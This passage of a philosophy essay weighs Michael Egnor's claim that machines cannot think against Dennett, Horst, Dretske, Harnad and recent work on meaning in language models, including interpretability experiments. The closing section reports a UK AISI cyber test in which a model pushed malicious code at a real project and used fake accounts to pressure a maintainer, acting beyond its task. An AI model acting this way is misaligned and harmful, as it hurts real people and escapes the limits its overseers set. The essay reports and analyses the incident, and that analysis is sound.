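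Aristotelians go further, because they think natural things are directed at ends even where there is no mind. Egnor agrees, and told Flynn that a thing's purpose is the most important of its causes and that nobody could understand the heart without knowing it is for pumping blood. Being *for* something is different from being *about* something, since a heart has no thoughts about blood. But if a heart is for pumping blood, then unthinking matter can be directed at something beyond itself, and the gap between mind and matter is much narrower than in Egnor's contrast between thoughts and rocks. The claim that no material thing is about anything fits Brentano's views better than Aquinas's.

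Thomists can answer that the relevant contrast is between natural things and artifacts. Egnor calls AI an artifact in Aquinas's sense, something people have constructed. Aristotle used the example of a wooden bed, which would grow into a tree, not another bed, if someone buried it and it sprouted. The wood has tendencies of its own, but being a bed is a use that people impose on it. On this account, silicon and copper also have natural tendencies, but computing is not one of them. A dog's perceptions have meaning because perceiving belongs to her nature, whereas a computer's states have only the meaning its makers and users give them.

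This answer helps Egnor more than his premise about matter does, because it gives him a principled reason to treat a brain and a computer differently. It also addresses a gap in the appeal to an immaterial intellect. Egnor believes that God creates each human soul at conception, but as Turing pointed out in 1950, God could presumably give a soul to a machine as well. A Thomist can reply that a soul is the form of a living body, not something that can be added to any object, so a machine is the wrong kind of thing to have one.

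The argument now depends on Aristotle's division between natures and artifacts, which few defenders of thinking machines accept. Even on Aristotelian terms, being made by people does not settle whether a thing has a nature. Water that a chemist makes from hydrogen and oxygen is still water. If engineers built Searle's artificial nervous system and it grew, repaired itself and pursued ends of its own, a Thomist would have to consider whether it was alive. Calling it an organism rather than a machine would preserve the claim that no machine can think, but only by changing what counts as a machine.

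## Whether a machine's states can have meaning of their own, and whether it matters

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett rejected Egnor and Searle's shared belief that human thoughts have intrinsic meaning. He held that human thoughts get their meaning from evolution, much as a machine's states get theirs from its designers. If he was right, Egnor cannot show that machines don't think by showing that the meaning of their states comes from somewhere else, because the meaning of human thoughts does too.

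### Dennett's drinks machine and survival robot

Dennett used the example of a drinks machine that accepts American quarters. A quarter puts the machine into a particular internal state. If a worthless metal disc of the right size and weight puts it into the same state, the machine has made a mistake. If someone then moves the machine to Panama to collect quarter-balboas, which have the same size and weight as quarters, that state means that a quarter-balboa has arrived, and an American quarter counts as the fake. Nothing inside the machine has changed, so Dennett concluded that the machine's job determines what the state means.

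Egnor could accept all this about a drinks machine, but Dennett thought it was true of people as well. He imagined someone who wants to reach the 25th century in a freezing capsule and builds a robot to protect the capsule. The robot has to find energy and avoid danger for centuries with nobody to instruct it, so it must make its own plans. Anyone who says the robot's intentionality is merely derived, because it exists to serve its builder, has to explain why people are different, since on an evolutionary account human brains exist because they helped genes copy themselves.

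Horst (1996), in *Symbols, Computation, and Intentionality*, considers two readings of Dennett's comparison. Dennett might mean that genes literally have intentions, which is hard to believe. Or he might mean that if one thing can get its meaning from another, there is no obvious reason for the chain to stop at human thoughts. The second reading is a better argument. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) similarly rejects the distinction between original and derived intentionality, for both silicon and biological tissue.

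Egnor could reply that not all meaning can be derived, because derived meaning must come from something that already has meaning. Dennett's answer was that meaning developed gradually in creatures produced by natural selection, which itself understood nothing and had no purposes. But Dennett accepted the consequence that often no fact determines exactly what a thought is about, which many people find incredible. Someone who wonders whether the soup needs salt seems to know what he is wondering without having to consider the history of his species. Dennett's robot does show that serving someone else's purpose doesn't prevent a thing from having a mind. Denying that human thoughts have intrinsic meaning goes further, and requires distrusting how thinking seems from the inside.

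### Getting meaning from people and depending on them for it

Horst, himself a critic of the computational theory of mind, points out that "derived intentionality" is ambiguous. A thing's meaning is *causally derived* if something else with the same meaning helped produce it. It is *conceptually dependent* if calling the thing meaningful is only an indirect way of talking about the people who use or interpret it. He illustrates conceptual dependence with Aristotle's remarks on the word "healthy". Calling fish a healthy food means that it is good for the people who eat it, not that the fish on the plate is in good health. Similarly, saying that the ink on a shopping list is about milk may only mean that people use it to express thoughts about milk.

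A state's meaning can be causally derived from other people's thoughts without being conceptually dependent on them. A schoolgirl's belief about Napoleon is causally derived, because her teacher's beliefs helped to produce it. Yet the belief is her own, and it would still be about Napoleon if her teacher died and nobody ever asked her about it.

Egnor wrote in 2018 that the only meaning in computation is what human minds put into it and extract from it. People wrote the text on which developers train language models, so human thought certainly helped to cause whatever meaning the models' states have. But Egnor needs to show that those states are about something only when someone reads the output, and this doesn't follow from their human origin. Horst reaches a similar verdict on Searle. He thinks Searle showed that speech, writing and the symbols in computers get their meaning from people,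 but not that every possible symbol must. Horst adds that anyone who believes in another source of meaning has to say what it is.

### Causes, functions and the senses

The philosophers Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan tried to explain how a physical state can have meaning of its own. The simplest proposal is that a state is about whatever causes it, as smoke is a sign of fire. But this doesn't explain how a belief can be false. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate the difficulty with a case from Fodor. Suppose that dogs cause a certain state in someone's brain, and that in poor light horses sometimes cause it too. If the state is about whatever causes it, it means "dog, or horse in poor light", so the person isn't mistaken when a horse causes it.

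Dretske and Millikan used the idea of a function to explain how a state can misrepresent something. A heart that doesn't pump is faulty, whether or not anyone knows what hearts are for. Similarly, a state can have the function of indicating something and fail to indicate it.

Dretske's example was a kind of bacterium that contains tiny magnets. In the northern hemisphere the magnets point it north and downward, away from the oxygen-rich surface water that would kill it. A bar magnet held above the water can lure it up to its death. The bacterium's steering has then gone wrong, whether or not anyone interprets the magnets. But Dretske's theory does not easily settle whether the magnets' job was to indicate magnetic north or safe water. Millikan would choose safe water, because the steering benefits the bacterium only if it leads there. A defender of the argument from determinate meaning will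 doubt that such answers could ever be precise enough for mathematics.

Both philosophers make meaning depend on history, which has an odd result. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact physical copy of a man. On a strict version of Millikan's theory, this Swampman would have no thoughts, because nothing in him evolved or learned to do anything. The philosopher Nicholas Shea accepts that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but thinks they could acquire it as he learned from successes and failures. Landau and Keren point out that this possibility matters for language models, which learned but did not evolve.

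The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the problem for machines. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary can look up characters but will find only more characters, and will never learn what any of them refer to. Harnad proposed connecting the most basic symbols to an ability to pick things out by sight or touch. A machine that could recognize horses and stripes could then learn from words alone that a zebra is a horse with stripes. Searle had already argued that a robot's camera would only supply more symbols to shuffle. Harnad thought that recognizing a horse isn't symbol-shuffling, so Searle's argument does not apply to his machine. Egnor could answer that telling horses from cows is still not understanding what a horse is, and Harnad left open whether such a machine would understand anything.

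### What training gives a language model

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) argue that some language models can already have states with intrinsic meaning, even without a camera, though they do not claim that the models understand anything. Their argument begins with a causal chain in which the world affects people, people write about it, and their writing shapes the model. This connection is indirect, but most people also know of enriched uranium only from others' words, and their thoughts are still about uranium.

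To allow for mistakes, the model also needs a function that involves the world. Predicting the next word isn't enough, because a model can predict a false sentence perfectly. But developers usually then have people rank the model's answers, partly for truthfulness, and adjust the model to give more answers like the ones ranked highly. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this gives the model the function of producing true statements. A false answer is then a failure by the standard of the model's own training, even if no reader notices.

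The argument's weak point is that people can reward only what they *believe* to be true. If convincing falsehoods earn the same reward, the model's function may be to convince people, and Fodor's problem about dogs and horses returns. *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'* (Cojocariu, 2026) accepts that what matters is how a representation refers to things in the world, but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Still, the argument answers one of Egnor's claims. Developers choose what a model should be good at, but an automatic procedure sets the billions of numbers inside it, so no programmer or user assigned whatever jobs its internal states do.

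Egnor grants that text on a screen has the meaning people give it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) defend a more extreme conclusion in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a definite meaning only if the speaker has suitable intentions. Suppose Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying animal, and says that a bat is stuck there. It is actually a cricket bat. Everyone else takes her to mean the cricket bat, but what she said was false because she meant the animal. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that language models have no such intentions, so nothing settles what "bat" means when a model produces it.

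As part of their evidence, Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. That is true only at the start, because the model then adjusts the numbers to the surrounding words, and they come to differ for the two kinds of bat. They also argue that people could interpret any set of numbers in endless ways, which is true, but so is the same claim about patterns of firing neurons. Their view also doesn't require an immaterial mind. They hold that an unspoken intention consists in links between a speaker's internal representations and what the speaker does. If so, whether a machine has such an intention is partly an empirical question.

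### Turning Texas into California

Researchers have found many internal states in language models that match features of the world. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found states in Meta's Llama-2 models that track places and times. The survey also cautions that a match does not prove that a state represents the feature. Larger models will have more matches by chance. Changing a state and observing what the model then does gives better evidence, because it shows whether the model uses that state.

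Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an experiment of this kind in 2025. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered "Austin". They had trained a second, more readable network to imitate parts of the model, and used it to break down the model's activity into "features", patterns that become active for a recognizable subject. Between the features for Dallas and those for Austin they found features for Texas, which the sentence did not mention. When they suppressed these and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". Features for Georgia produced "Atlanta", and those for British Columbia produced "Victoria". The researchers said the method gave them satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

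Hattiangadi and Schoubye had written that a model asked for directions has no memories of the places, only information about which pieces of text tend to occur together. The Texas features fit that description badly, because they connect a city to its state and the state to its capital, and replacing them with another state's features changes the answer to that state's capital.

Egnor could still deny that the features are *about* Texas. The researchers chose the label, and the experiment shows the features connected only to other features and to words, not to the place. Coelho Mollo and Millière would answer that the place shaped what people wrote and the writing shaped the features. The two sides disagree about whether such a chain is enough to make the features about Texas, and swapping more features would not settle it. But the experiment makes it harder to say that all the meaning comes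 from the reader, because the features would lead the model from Dallas to Austin even if nobody read the answer.

### Mathematics that nobody had thought of

Egnor wrote in Mind Matters in 2019 that all the mathematics in a computer program is "really just human thought". On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, among them an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. It concerns puzzles in which every rule links two unknowns, so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. In some puzzles a single solution satisfies nearly all the rules, while in others every attempt breaks nearly all of them. The conjecture, now a theorem, is that telling the two kinds apart is NP-hard, which means, roughly, that no fast method exists unless one exists for a huge range of other problems that computer scientists believe have none. It implies that for many practical problems, even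 slightly improving on a standard method of finding approximate answers is also NP-hard.

The computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz had worked toward a proof for years. Her husband, Aaronson, published her first reactions the next day in *The Mathocalypse* (2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", unlike the codes that people in the field had been using. Aaronson added that humans had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs so far. The one Moshkovitz described came with a certificate from Lean, a program that checks proofs step by step.

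If Egnor meant that some person had already had every mathematical thought a computer produces, this proof refutes him. He could say instead that the AI drew on human work, which it did. Another computer scientist, Subhash Khot, posed the problem, and the proof cites a great deal of earlier research. People were also making progress of their own. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three researchers rushed out a milestone result when they heard rumors of the AI proof. But human mathematicians also learn from earlier work, and nobody concludes that their new theorems are just their teachers' thoughts.

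Egnor's best answer, as with a chatbot's new sentences, is that the symbols get their meaning from human conventions. He can then still claim that the meaning is derived, but not that the mathematics is human *thought*, because a convention for reading symbols is not a thought about this particular code. He can also point out that Lean checks proofs by form alone, so a correct proof is not by itself evidence that whatever produced it understood it. But if electrical circuits can produce new mathematics, the fact that people produce it is no reason to look for an immaterial cause. Egnor would have to appeal to people's understanding of the mathematics.

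### Malevolence and harm

Egnor concluded in 2018 that machines "will never become malevolent and harm mankind". In his view, people may use machines to do harm, on purpose or by accident, as they do with cars, but the malevolence or carelessness is in the person, not the car.

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In the most serious case, according to AISI (2026), the model instead tried to get malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. AISI says that no real-world harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 test runs the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organizations.

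Malevolence means wanting someone to suffer harm, so nothing can be malevolent without a mind. If Egnor is right that machines cannot have minds, then by definition no machine will ever be malevolent. But a machine can do harm without malevolence, as a flood can. An AI can do so in a more dangerous way, by pursuing a task through steps that nobody asked for. There is no sign that Mythos 5 wished the maintainer ill. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the test in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on poor grounds, that the people it was targeting were not real. It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They found similar results in models from other companies.

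The experiments in *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (2026) suggest that a language model writing code keeps to a goal by repeatedly inferring it from the text in its context. A Thomist may deny that this is a goal in the full sense, but neither the finding nor the code the model writes depends on whether the model's states have intrinsic meaning.

Egnor would reply that the people who built or used the machine are at fault, and here the evidence supports him. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff test models under deliberately permissive conditions, with some safety filters disabled and access to the internet. Cyber Daily reports that they had also set up the tasks incorrectly, with no apparent solution, and that AISI thought this had pushed the models toward more extreme methods. One doesn't have to be a dualist to agree with Egnor about blame. The engineer Joseph Keshet, who takes no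 position on whether intentionality is physical, argues in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) that language models have only derived intentionality and that responsibility for what they do stays with their designers, deployers and users and with institutions.

But who is to blame is a separate question from how much danger there is. A car doesn't look for another route when the road is closed, and a careful driver can foresee most of what it will do. By contrast, AISI's staff, who test dangerous models for a living, said they had not anticipated how far the models would go. Anyone who took Egnor's sentence as reassurance and left a capable model unsupervised would be making the kind of careless mistake he warns about. AISI no longer gives models internet access as standard in its cyber tests, and someone who agreed with Egnor about minds would have just as much reason to take that precaution.
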